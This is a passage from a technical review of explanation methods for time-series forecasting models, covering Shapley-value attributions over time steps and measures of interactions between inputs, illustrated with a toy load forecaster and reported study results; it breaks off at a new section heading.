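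The choice of unit also changes the scores. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to its forecast if it has been hot for two hours in a row on a working day, and nothing otherwise. If the players are the two hourly temperature cells and the working-day flag, each gets one third, so temperature gets two thirds in total. If the players are the whole temperature series and the flag, each gets one half. The Shapley values of a series' cells therefore do not generally sum to the Shapley value of the series, and two analysts who choose different units can correctly report different scores for temperature.

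### Nudging one time step at a time

Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, work with single time steps but do not use Shapley values. They raise or lower a series around one time step by up to 10%, rerun the model, and divide the change in each predicted step by the size of the input change. Repeating this for every input step gives a table of input steps against predicted steps.

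For a window of 20 steps and six sizes of change, this takes about 120 runs. ShapTime would need 2²⁰, or about a million, at the same resolution. Each change is a smooth bump, which is more plausible than a spike but blurs the result. With the published settings, the steps on either side of the target step change by up to 78% as much as it does in relative terms, and the next steps out by up to 37%. In hourly data, a score for 3 p.m. therefore also reflects the hours from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m.

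Kreuzer and colleagues made such tables for 60 combinations of model and dataset and sorted them by eye. In 24 of the tables, the last input step drove the entire forecast, and the average error was 96% of a naive forecast's. Another 12 had diagonal stripes across the whole table, the pattern a seasonal cycle makes in this format, and their average error was 42% of the naive forecast's. For monthly rainfall, a transformer's table had stripes twelve months apart, while a recurrent model relied on the last month and did considerably worse.

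The rainfall comparison is the more convincing evidence because both models had the same task. The link between pattern and error across datasets could also arise because some series, often including exchange rates, have little structure beyond their latest value. A good model of such a series relies on the last step and still cannot do much better than the naive forecast.

### How TempShap works

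TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives every input cell a Shapley value for every predicted step:

1. **Players.** Each cell is a player, so the weather window has 336.
2. **Masking.** An absent cell takes the average of its series in the training data.
3. **Payoff.** For a set S of cells that keep their actual values, the payoff at one predicted step is v(S) = −(y − ŷ_S)², where y is the value that actually occurred and ŷ_S is the forecast from the partly masked window.
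4. **Orderings.** Start with everything masked, restore the cells one at a time in random order, and record how much each one changes the payoff. Then do the same in the reverse order, and average the two results for each cell. Repeat with new random orders and average again.
5. **Profiles.** Average the absolute scores over windows and predicted steps to get a series' profile over the input window. Average them over windows and input positions to get its profile over the horizon.

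One ordering takes 337 model runs, so the 32 pairs of orderings that Zhao and colleagues use for their profiles take 21,568 runs per window. Each run predicts all 24 hours, so scoring every horizon separately requires no extra runs.

Reversing the order helps because it swaps which feature in each pair comes later. In the toy forecaster, whichever of c and d is switched on later gets the whole product of 1.0, so averaging an ordering with its reverse gives each exactly 0.5. With the forecast as payoff, one ordering and its reverse are therefore enough for the toy model, while 100 independent orderings left a standard error of 0.05.

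With paired orderings, sampling error comes only from interactions among three or more cells. For DLinear, even the squared error has no interactions among more than two cells, so one pair of orderings gives exact values. For an LSTM on the weather data, 32 pairs had a relative error of 4.2%, compared with 10.7% for the same number of independent orderings. For a transformer on exchange rates, pairing barely helped, and the error was still 36%.

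### Explaining the error, not the forecast

The payoff contains y, so nobody can calculate TempShap scores until the outcome is known. They measure how much each cell reduced the error, which is not the same as how much it moved the forecast. The toy model makes the difference plain. Its forecast is 2.5, and the scores below use the same zero baseline as before:

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
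| Shapley value for the forecast | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value for the error, if load turns out to be 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.25 |
| Shapley value for the error, if load turns out to be 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

The forecast is the same in all three rows. If load turns out to be 2.5, last hour's load gets most of the credit for a perfect forecast. If it turns out to be 1.0, every input made the forecast worse, temperature and the flag most of all. These attributions help explain why a forecast failed, but an operator who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is high needs the first row.

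The timing profiles are less sensitive to the choice of payoff. When Zhao and colleagues used the forecast itself as the payoff, the average position of the attribution moved by at most 0.3 time steps, and the top-ranked series changed in only one of nine cases. The signs and sizes of individual scores do change with the payoff.

### Finding a planted signal

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a known answer. Positions in the 24-step window run from 0, the oldest, to 23, the newest. The target was the average of one series over positions 8 to 10, plus the average of a second series over positions 16 to 18, plus noise. They trained an LSTM on these data, applied several attribution methods, and calculated the average position for each series, weighted by the size of the attribution at each position. The true centres are 9 for the first series and 17 for the second.

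| Method | Unit | First centre (true: 9) | Second centre (true: 17) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | cell | 9.4 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| PAX-TS | cell | 9.4 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | group over segment | 13.0 | 11.5 | 64.2 |
| WindowSHAP | block of time | – | – | 0.2 |

Both of TempShap's errors are towards the middle of the window, at 11.5. Small random scores on irrelevant cells would cause this, since absolute values cannot cancel. An even spread of 11 to 16% of the attribution over the window would account for both errors.

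GroupSegment-SHAP missed both signals, but the test made success unlikely. The series were correlated in blocks, so its groups could not separate them, and their distribution stayed the same throughout the window, so there were no real shifts to cut at. It did better in Kim and Park's own test, where the planted signals were groups of variables over segments of time. The overlap between the highest-scoring cells and the planted ones, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.40 for their method and 0.08 for Kernel SHAP with single cells. Kim and Park acknowledge that this design may favour their method. A test with signals in narrow bands of single series likewise favours scoring single cells. On real data, nobody knows the signal's shape beforehand.

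Zhao and colleagues also planted effects that shrank by 15% with each predicted step, and the horizon profile followed the decline. When they planted effects of different sizes in four series, all shrinking at this rate, the scores fell but the ranking was stable from the first step, so the ranking alone would not have shown the decline.

### Real forecasters show no consistent preference for recent values

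One might expect a recurrent network, which reads the newest values last, to rely on them more than other models do. Zhao and colleagues compared three architectures on three datasets. The figures are the average positions of the attribution, so higher numbers mean more recent values:

| Dataset | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Jena | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Oil temperature in an electricity transformer | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
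| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

No architecture consistently has the most recent attribution centre. The LSTM's is the most recent on two datasets and the transformer's on the third, based on a single training run each. The one large gap, on exchange rates, depends on how masked cells are filled. When Zhao and colleagues filled them in from the remaining cells instead of using the training mean, the LSTM's centre moved back by 3.0 steps. That would put it about 11.3 steps back, further than the other two architectures' centres.

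A flat profile has its centre at 11.5, so these numbers fit the nearly flat profiles that Zhao and colleagues found in most cases. But a forecaster that used only the last hour and the same hour yesterday could also have its centre at 11.5. The average position alone is therefore a poor summary, and it is better to look at the whole profile.

The horizon results differ more clearly between models. For the weather data, the ranking of the series settled after two predicted hours with DLinear, 16 with the LSTM and 17 with the transformer. A ranking for the next few hours may therefore not hold for the whole day. The influence of the top series also rose and fell over the horizon instead of fading steadily.

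### Leaving inputs out instead of replacing them

Most forecasters have a fixed input size, so an analyst has to put something in place of a masked value. Time-series foundation models accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates, which makes it possible to leave an input out. Hertel and colleagues used this to calculate Shapley values for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, a model that treats each time step as a row in a table:

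- To withhold the oldest values, they shorten the history.
- To withhold more recent values, they mark them as missing for Chronos-2 and delete the rows for TabPFN-TS.
- To withhold a covariate, they remove the series.

The seven players were four periods of past load, plus temperature, irradiance and the holiday flag. They have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, few enough to run them all without sampling. One explanation took about 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and 6 minutes with TabPFN-TS.

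An input's attribution depends on whether the analyst withholds the input or replaces it with another value. If an analyst replaces yesterday's load with the average, the model treats a flat day as a real measurement and may forecast another one. The model can still infer the daily pattern from earlier weeks if yesterday's load is withheld, so the attribution measures what that load adds to the other inputs in each subset, rather than how it differs from an invented flat day.

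Both models forecast well in this study. Covariates reduced the mean absolute error of TabPFN-TS from 238.1 to 163.2 megawatts, close to the 156.2 of Chronos-2. A transformer that the researchers trained on 8.75 years of the operator's own data reached 150.2, and the same design with one year of data reached 213.4. The shares of total absolute attribution were as follows:

| Input | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
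|---|---|---|
| Load, last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Load, rest of the last week | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load, two to four weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load, earlier | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Holiday flag | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Irradiance | 2.7% | 2.7% |

For Chronos-2, the four periods look about equally important, but the last day has only 24 hours, while the earliest period has about 7,500 at the model's maximum history. An average hour in the last day therefore gets roughly 300 times as much importance as one in the earliest period. The even split is largely a result of where the researchers set the boundaries between periods.

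The individual scores show more clearly than the shares how the two models differ. TabPFN-TS used the holiday flag, which also marks Sundays, to lower its forecasts on Sundays and raise them again on Mondays. Chronos-2 hardly used the flag on those days because it inferred the weekly pattern from past load. Both models raised the forecast when a cold day was colder than the day before, which fits the use of electric heating. Hertel and colleagues take this agreement with domain knowledge as a sign that the models make meaningful use of the covariates. Their inference is reasonable, but an inaccurate attribution can also look sensible.

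### The same calendar in seven forms

Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two more models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. They used data from road traffic, public transport, bike hire, electricity and water supply. They encoded the hour, weekday and holidays in seven numerical forms, gave these to four models, and forecast nine hourly series a day ahead for a year. One form uses 32 columns of zeros and ones. Another, a target encoding, represents each hour by the series' average past value at that hour on that type of day.

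The table shows errors relative to the typical error of repeating the value from a week earlier. "Best" is the best of the seven forms for each model and type of day.

| Model | Holidays, no calendar | Holidays, best | Other days, no calendar | Other days, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
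| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the same calendar information was given as 32 columns, TiRex-2's holiday error rose from 1.23 to 2.26, slightly worse than with no calendar.

Kreusel and colleagues calculated attributions for two of the target encodings. The calendar accounted for 20 to 34% of total attribution on holidays and at most 14% on other days, which fits the pattern of accuracy gains. But a larger share does not always mean a better forecast. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 relied on the calendar more than Chronos-2 did, and its error rose from 0.602 without the calendar to 0.614 with one encoding and 0.633 with the other.

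The attributions were most useful for diagnosing a single failure. For a holiday in Madrid's traffic data, the researchers gave the models two covariates, one with the usual values for the hour and weekday and one with the usual values for holidays. The holiday covariate lowered the forecast in three of the models. It did not do so in TiRex-2, where the two covariates nearly cancelled out and the forecast was too high.

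The calendar shares are not comparable with the 4.5% and 6.5% that Hertel and colleagues found for their holiday flag. A target encoding consists of averages of past values, and Kreusel and colleagues leave it unchanged when they withhold the past values themselves, so some of what they count as calendar would count as past load in Hertel and colleagues' study. A smaller effect lowers the calendar shares. When a subset contains no past values, Kreusel and colleagues use the average of the history as the forecast, so a covariate gets no credit in the one fifth of orderings in which it comes before all four periods of the past.

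### Units that mean something to the user

All these units are pieces of the input, which may not match how people think. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* that a clinician may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but understands "onset of tachycardia". They criticise TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, among other methods, for reducing a model's reasoning to which stretch of time was important. A user who learns this still doesn't know what to change to get a different prediction.

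They want the model's own variables to represent the concepts its users think in, so better labels for the scores would not be enough. Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature and thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress and wear. The model's internal variables would have to equal these quantities, and continue to equal them as the model projects them forward in time. The relations between the variables would also have to obey constraints the engineer understands, for example that more thermal stress never reduces wear. Training such a model would normally require labelled examples of each concept.

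The objection is stronger for some forecasting models than for others. De Felice and colleagues accept that understandable relations are enough when the inputs already correspond to the concepts people reason with. This is mostly true of load, temperature and a holiday flag, but not of a single voltage reading from an electrocardiogram, so a score for each cell is of little use to a doctor reading one.

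They also argue that after-the-fact explanations are not guaranteed to reflect what a model uses, because the explanation is a different model. This fairly describes methods that fit a simple model to imitate a complicated one, but it fits Shapley values less well, since they come from running the forecaster itself. For DLinear, whose cell contributions follow directly from its weights, Zhao and colleagues recovered the correct values on all three real datasets when they used the forecast as the payoff.

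The proposal by De Felice and colleagues also does not help explain an existing forecaster, because it requires building a different one. It is uncertain whether the new model would forecast as well. The evidence they cite on accuracy comes mainly from models of static data and from language models, and they describe extending the accuracy-preserving techniques to time series as an open research direction.

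## How the interaction of two inputs is defined and measured

A score for one input, or for one group of inputs, doesn't show whether its effect on the forecast depends on other inputs. In the toy forecaster, temperature and the working-day flag each have a Shapley value of 0.5. They would have the same values if each added 0.5 to the forecast regardless of the other. Second-order measures can distinguish this additive case from an interaction.

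### Departure from additivity

An interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another, is a departure from additivity. As Friedman and Popescu note in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), if xᵢ and xⱼ do not interact, the function splits into a sum:

f(x) = g(all inputs except xᵢ) + h(all inputs except xⱼ)

Both parts can be arbitrarily complicated. Load may respond to temperature along a sharply bent curve, but if that curve is the same on every day of the week, temperature does not interact with the working-day flag.

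Correlation between inputs affects which interactions a model learns, although it is not itself an interaction. Suppose the true effect of last hour's load is proportional to its square. The load an hour earlier is nearly the same, so a forecaster that multiplies the two loads together will fit almost as well. That forecaster then contains an interaction that doesn't exist in the grid. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and point out that even a highly accurate model can contain them.

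Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. If a sales model multiplies usual sales by 1.2 during a promotion, the promotion adds 20 units for an item that usually sells 100 but only 2 for an item that usually sells 10, so promotion and usual sales interact. On a natural log scale, the promotion adds 0.18 for both items, so the two inputs don't interact.

Some models receive products of their inputs as additional inputs. The network in *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider, 2026) uses the current reflectivity of snow, the air temperature, the snowfall and the height of the sun to predict how fast the reflectivity changes. It also receives reflectivity times temperature and reflectivity times snowfall, so it does not have to learn multiplication. These products are a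 starting point for finding interactions, but later layers can create others or cancel the ones supplied, so the measures below treat the model as a whole.

### Subtracting rows and columns

With the two loads at their actual values, the toy forecaster gives these forecasts:

| | Day off (d = 0) | Working day (d = 1) | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature (c = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
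| Hot (c = 2) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Column mean | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

To isolate the interaction, subtract from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. For a hot working day, this gives 2.5 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 1.75 = 0.25. The full result is:

| | Day off | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Hot | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If heat raised the forecast by the same amount on every day, all four cells would be zero.

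The second difference puts the same information into one number. It is the effect of heat on a working day minus its effect on a day off, or (2.5 − 1.5) − (1.5 − 1.5) = 1.0. Most second-order measures are averages of second differences or of mixed partial derivatives, which are their equivalent for very small changes in the inputs.

### Measures that use derivatives

For very small changes, the second difference divided by the sizes of the two changes becomes the mixed second derivative:

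mixed derivativeᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

In the toy model, it is 0.5 for temperature and the flag, and 0 for every other pair. Like the gradient, it is a rate and depends on units.

The mixed derivative also describes the model at only one point. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on. The output is flat around all four combinations of the switches, so the mixed derivative is zero there, even though the switches interact as strongly as they could. Integrated Gradients does not help, because it gives the same scores when both switches are on as when both are off, if the baseline has both off.

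Their solution, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It measures how much input j contributes to the attribution of input i:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′) dα dβ

For temperature and the flag, the derivative is 0.5 everywhere and the average of αβ is 0.25, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The scores form a table with a row and a column for each input, and this 0.25 appears twice, once for (c, d) and once for (d, c). An input's diagonal entry is its Integrated Gradients score minus the other entries in its row. The diagonal entries are 0.25 each for temperature and the flag, and 1.2 and 0.3 for the two loads, so the whole table adds up to 2.5. With both switches on, the off-diagonal scores are negative and cancel the positive diagonal ones, so the method distinguishes this case from both being off.

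Networks built from the ReLU activation, max(0, z), are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^(sz))/s, without retraining the network. A larger s keeps the function closer to the original but requires more integration steps. An LSTM doesn't need the replacement because its activations are already smooth.

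The working-day flag causes a different problem because Integrated Hessians evaluates the forecaster at flag values such as 0.3, which never occur in training and don't correspond to any real day.

### Measures that use masked outputs

The Shapley interaction index needs only the forecasts for partly masked inputs. For a set S of other inputs that keep their actual values, the second difference is

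Δᵢⱼ(S) = f(x_S∪{i,j}) − f(x_S∪{i}) − f(x_S∪{j}) + f(x_S)

The index averages this over all such sets. In the notation used for Shapley values, the formula that Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) give in *shapiq*, which describes a software package for such calculations, is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(S)

For temperature and the flag, S can be empty, {a}, {b} or {a, b}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The second difference is 1.0 in every case because the loads enter the forecast separately, so the index is also 1.0.

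Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, wanted a table that adds up like the one from Integrated Hessians. Their SHAP interaction values split the index equally between two entries and assign whatever is left of each Shapley value to the input itself:

Φᵢⱼ = Φⱼᵢ = Iᵢⱼ/2

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ over j ≠ i of Φᵢⱼ

The two off-diagonal entries for temperature and the flag are each 0.5. Each input also has a Shapley value of 0.5, so its main effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm, but it works only for decision trees. With a neural forecaster, one has to evaluate every subset of the inputs or a sample of subsets.

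### One joint effect, split in different ways

| Measure | Entry (c, d) | Entry (d, c) | Main effect of c | Main effect of d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 for the pair | – | – | – | 1.0 |

The mixed derivative is a rate, and it matches the SHAP interaction value here only by coincidence. The other three measures divide the same 1.0 according to different conventions. A reader who saw 0.25 in one paper and 1.0 in another could easily conclude that the second model's interaction was four times as strong.

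The convention behind Integrated Hessians is the hardest to defend. It gives temperature a main effect of 0.25, but raising the temperature from the baseline does nothing as long as the flag is off. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. In their example, x₁ + x₁x₂², the method assigns five ninths of the product term to the main effects. This happens because the method varies both inputs together, so it cannot separate each input's own effect from their joint effect.

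Baniecki and colleagues instead hold one input at its actual value and calculate how much each other input adds to the held input's attribution. The result can depend on which input is held. For the product 0.25c²d, which also adds 1.0 to the forecast, and with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, the flag adds two thirds to temperature's score, while temperature adds one third to the flag's. Both main effects are correctly zero. The asymmetry comes from how Integrated Gradients divides credit and is not evidence that one input controls the other.

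### Moving the baseline

For the toy model, the Shapley interaction index of temperature and the flag is

I = 0.5(c − c′)(d − d′)

where c′ and d′ are the baselines. The forecast is for the same hot working day in every row:

| Baseline | Index |
|---|---|
| Average temperature, day off (c′ = 0, d′ = 0) | 1.0 |
| Warm day off (c′ = 1, d′ = 0) | 0.5 |
| Very hot day off (c′ = 3, d′ = 0) | −0.5 |
| Average temperature, working day (c′ = 0, d′ = 1) | 0 |

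Moving the temperature baseline from 0 to 1 halves the index, because half of the heat is now part of the baseline. The other half of the joint effect becomes a main effect of the flag, because switching the flag on in already warm weather raises the forecast by 0.5 without any further heat.

The last row is the most likely to mislead. If an operator compares today with another working day, every pair that includes the flag scores zero, even though the forecaster is the same. A zero from a single baseline is therefore weak evidence that two inputs do not interact. The mixed derivative has no baseline and is 0.5 throughout.

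### What a negative score can mean

Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive second difference as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, meaning that the two inputs' contributions partly overlap. The table above shows that the sign can depend on the baseline. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out another ambiguity, which two simple forecasters can illustrate.

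The first adds 1.0 if the weather is hot or humid, and we want to explain its forecast for a hot, humid day. The second adds 1.0 if it is hot and a working day, and we want to explain its forecast for a hot day off. The baseline is a distribution in which each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The index is

- 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for heat and humidity
- 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for heat and the working-day flag

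The scores are identical. But humidity makes the heat unnecessary, whereas the day off prevents the heat from having any effect.

Oh separates substitution from gating by also measuring what the remaining inputs do without the heat. Humidity alone raises the forecast 0.25 above its average, so heat is redundant. The day-off flag alone lowers it by 0.25, so the flag has gated the effect of heat. In tests on models with a known mechanism, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while Oh's labels identified them in about three quarters of cases. Labels derived from Shapley interaction values did about as well overall, which suggests that the improvement comes from the additional measurement and not from a better estimate of the interaction. The tests used tabular models, whose inputs are table columns with no time order.

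### Friedman's H-squared

The measures so far can explain a single forecast. Friedman's H-squared statistic describes a pair over a whole data set, using averaged predictions. To find the partial dependence of the model on two inputs, set them to chosen values in every window, leave the rest of each window alone, and average the forecasts. Doing this for many values gives a surface F̂ᵢⱼ, and setting one input at a time gives curves F̂ᵢ and F̂ⱼ. After shifting all three to have a mean of zero, Friedman and Popescu calculate

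H²ᵢⱼ = Σ [F̂ᵢⱼ − F̂ᵢ − F̂ⱼ]² / Σ F̂ᵢⱼ²

where both sums run over the data. The statistic is the share of the surface's variation that the two separate curves cannot account for. If the four cells of the two-way table are equally common, the numerator is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the denominator is 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75, so H² is one third.

The denominator makes H² a poor way to rank pairs. If the forecaster also had a temperature effect of 1.0 per degree of deviation, the same on all days, the interaction would be unchanged, but H² would fall from 0.33 to 0.04. Two inputs that barely affect the forecast can score close to 1 if their small effect takes the form of a product. Friedman and Popescu recommend H² for detecting interactions, including unimportant ones, and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output when importance matters. That variance is the same for every pair,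 so the ranking then depends only on the numerator.

In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on twelve artificial functions with known interactions. They rated each interaction measure by Recall@15, the share of true pairs that appear in its top 15. H² reached 0.48, and dropping its normalisation raised this to 0.88. Most of the false pairs that H² ranked highly joined two inputs with no effect on the target. On neural networks, unnormalised H² reached 0.95 and Integrated Hessians 0.94, so leakage seems to distort the size of the scores more than their order.

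A global score also depends on how often each value occurs. For a product such as 0.5cd, the typical size of the interaction is 0.5 times the standard deviation of c times that of d. A flag that is on five days in seven has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a flag for ten public holidays a year has one of 0.16. With the same coefficient, the holiday interaction scores about a third as high, even though it changes the forecast just as much when its flag is on.

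The practical requirements are as follows:

| Measure | What it needs | Covers | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | Second derivatives at the input | One forecast | None |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives between baseline and input | One forecast | Baseline |
| Shapley interaction index, SHAP interaction values | Forecasts with inputs masked | One forecast | Baseline |
| H² | Forecasts averaged over many windows | A data set | The data set |

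### Whether a second model learns the same interaction

A fitted model contains at least a weak interaction between nearly every pair of inputs, because it fits some of the noise in its training data. A ranking of pairs does not show which interactions reflect only noise. To check this, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, use it to generate artificial targets, and retrain the full model on them many times to see how large the interaction statistic gets by chance. This takes a lot of computation when there are many pairs. Gao and Sun estimate that keeping three pairs out of 1,225 would take about 63,000 retrainings with a proper correction for the number of tests.

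Their alternative, LENS, published in November 2026, trains only two models:

1. Split the data into three parts. Train one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For each pair of inputs, build a two-way table of averaged predictions from the first model and subtract the row and column means. The strength of the pair is the root mean square of the remaining values.
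3. Build the same table from the second model, taking the values of the other inputs from the third part of the data. Compare the two tables cell by cell, with r₁ and r₂ as the remaining values:

 θ = Σ r₁r₂ / Σ r₁²

4. Multiply θ by the strength to get the reproduced strength. Keep the pair if this is significantly greater than a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. The significance test allows for the number of pairs.

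θ is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and 0 if it reproduces none of it. A strong interaction with a different pattern does not count.

The 2% threshold is necessary because two models trained with the same algorithm share faint, spurious interactions. On artificial data with 50 inputs and no interactions, LENS with two neural networks kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 input pairs without the threshold and none with it. The second model is also necessary. When Gao and Sun applied the same threshold to a single XGBoost model on such data, they got about three false pairs in every run.

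They also tried the method on 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. In the first split of the data, the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, and 3% for the fifth-ranked pair, vehicle age and region.

The tables show that the age and brand interaction reproduced better because much of it came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and at most 0.19 for new cars of other brands. For age and region, each model had learned its own corrections for new cars in each region, often from only a few hundred cars, and these did not match between the two models. Over five splits, the average share reproduced was 90% for age and brand and 10% for age and region, so the contrast was not limited to the first split.

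Selecting pairs this way also improved predictions. With 20,000 policies per model, LENS kept 6.6 pairs on average. Adding these to a model without interactions reduced its error on new policies more than adding the same number of the strongest pairs or adding all 36. The pairs LENS kept in all five splits included driver age and bonus-malus level, which reflects the driver's claims record. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025), which describes a network limited to pairwise interactions, reports that driver age interacts most strongly with bonus-malus level in motor insurance data.

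Replication shows that the algorithm learns an interaction consistently, but the interaction may still not exist in the system that produced the data. In one artificial test, the target contained the product of two inputs, and the data also included a noisy copy of each input, correlated with the original at 0.9. With XGBoost, LENS returned the true pair in all 20 runs but added two pairs involving copies in 19 of them. With neural networks, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Neighbouring lags are often at least this strongly correlated, so a forecasting model could consistently learn the right interaction at the wrong lag.

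All of this evidence comes from models of tabular data, where each row is a separate policy, borrower or random draw. Windows cut from one time series overlap, so the three parts would have to come from separate periods, and a pair might then fail to replicate because conditions had changed. Few users of a time-series foundation model could train a second one, either. Still, the insurance result is a good reason not to trust an interaction just because it ranks near the top in one trained model.

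### Three inputs at once

A forecasting model may use combinations of inputs that no pair can represent. The model from the earlier example adds 1.0 to its forecast if it has been hot for two hours in a row on a working day. Any two of these three conditions interact only when the third also holds, so their second difference is 1.0 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0.5 for each pair, so the three pairs add up to 1.5, which is more than the whole effect of 1.0.

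SHAP interaction values offset the excess by lowering the main effects. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and interactions totaling 0.5, which leaves a main effect of −1/6, although none of the three inputs ever lowers the forecast. The Shapley–Taylor index, a variant that the *shapiq* package also offers, gives 1/3 to each pair and zero to each main effect. These numbers are easier to accept, but a model with three separate pairwise products, each worth 1/3, would have the same scores.

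Averaging predictions can hide a three-way interaction. If higher temperatures raise load more on working days than on other days in summer, but lower it more on working days in winter, the two patterns can cancel over a year. H² and LENS would then show no interaction between temperature and the working-day flag. Calculating them separately for each season would show both patterns.

Some measures cover interactions among three inputs. Friedman and Popescu extend H² to triples by subtracting the surfaces for pairs and adding back the curves for single inputs. On artificial data with 100 inputs, the extended measure correctly identified the only triple in the target. Butler and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients three times in succession, and with 500 samples they recovered both triples they had planted.

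There is some indirect evidence that real forecasting models contain such interactions. Zhao and colleagues still had a 36% sampling error with paired orderings for a transformer on exchange rates, and that error must come from these interactions. But they were explaining the model's squared error, and squaring a forecast that has only pairwise interactions creates interactions among up to four inputs. The transformer itself may therefore be simpler than the 36% figure suggests.

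How strongly two inputs interact can also depend on how many of the other inputs are present. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this for networks that process images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Pairs interacted strongly when few or nearly all of the other inputs were present, and weakly in between. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each possible number of other inputs present. If forecasting models behave similarly, the index will understate the interaction in a complete window, because it includes many half-masked windows in which the interaction is weak.

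### The number of pairs

A window of 336 cells has 336 × 335 / 2 = 56,280 pairs and about 6.3 million triples. Scoring each pair for each of 24 predicted hours would produce 1.35 million numbers per window. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that predict a person's chance of survival as a curve over time. Its method calculates interactions only at selected times, and it approximates them because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

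Computing time also limits the choice of measure. For a small network with 500 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 explanations. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few inputs, but it scaled better because graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives in parallel. LENS took about four minutes for 50 inputs, but it used 1.7 billion predictions from fast tree models. With 336 cells, the same settings would need about 46 times as many predictions, and the forecaster is probably much slower than those tree models.

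Oh reduces the work by first screening the inputs for how strongly each interacts with all the others taken together, which takes only a few runs per input and baseline sample. Oh then calculates interactions only for pairs among the top 12 inputs, which leaves 66 pairs instead of 56,280. In forecasting, the screen may miss an interaction spread over many neighbouring lags because each lag's part in it may be too weak to pass.

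Grouping the cells avoids this. Hertel and colleagues' seven inputs form only 21 pairs. Their 128 model runs per forecast are already enough to calculate the Shapley interaction index for every pair at every predicted hour, so the extra computing time would be negligible. The scores could show that the holiday flag interacts with the last day's load, but not which hours of that day are involved.

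## Estimating interactions from activations and weights

Measures based on masking use only the forecaster's outputs, so they can show that two inputs interact but not where in the network this happens. Locating the interaction requires the weights and the activations, which are the output values of the units inside the network. Working inside the network can also be much faster, because one backward pass gives the derivatives for every input at once. But the results are easy to misread, because a unit can be strongly active, or have large weights from two inputs, without contributing to any interaction between inputs.

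### One hidden layer

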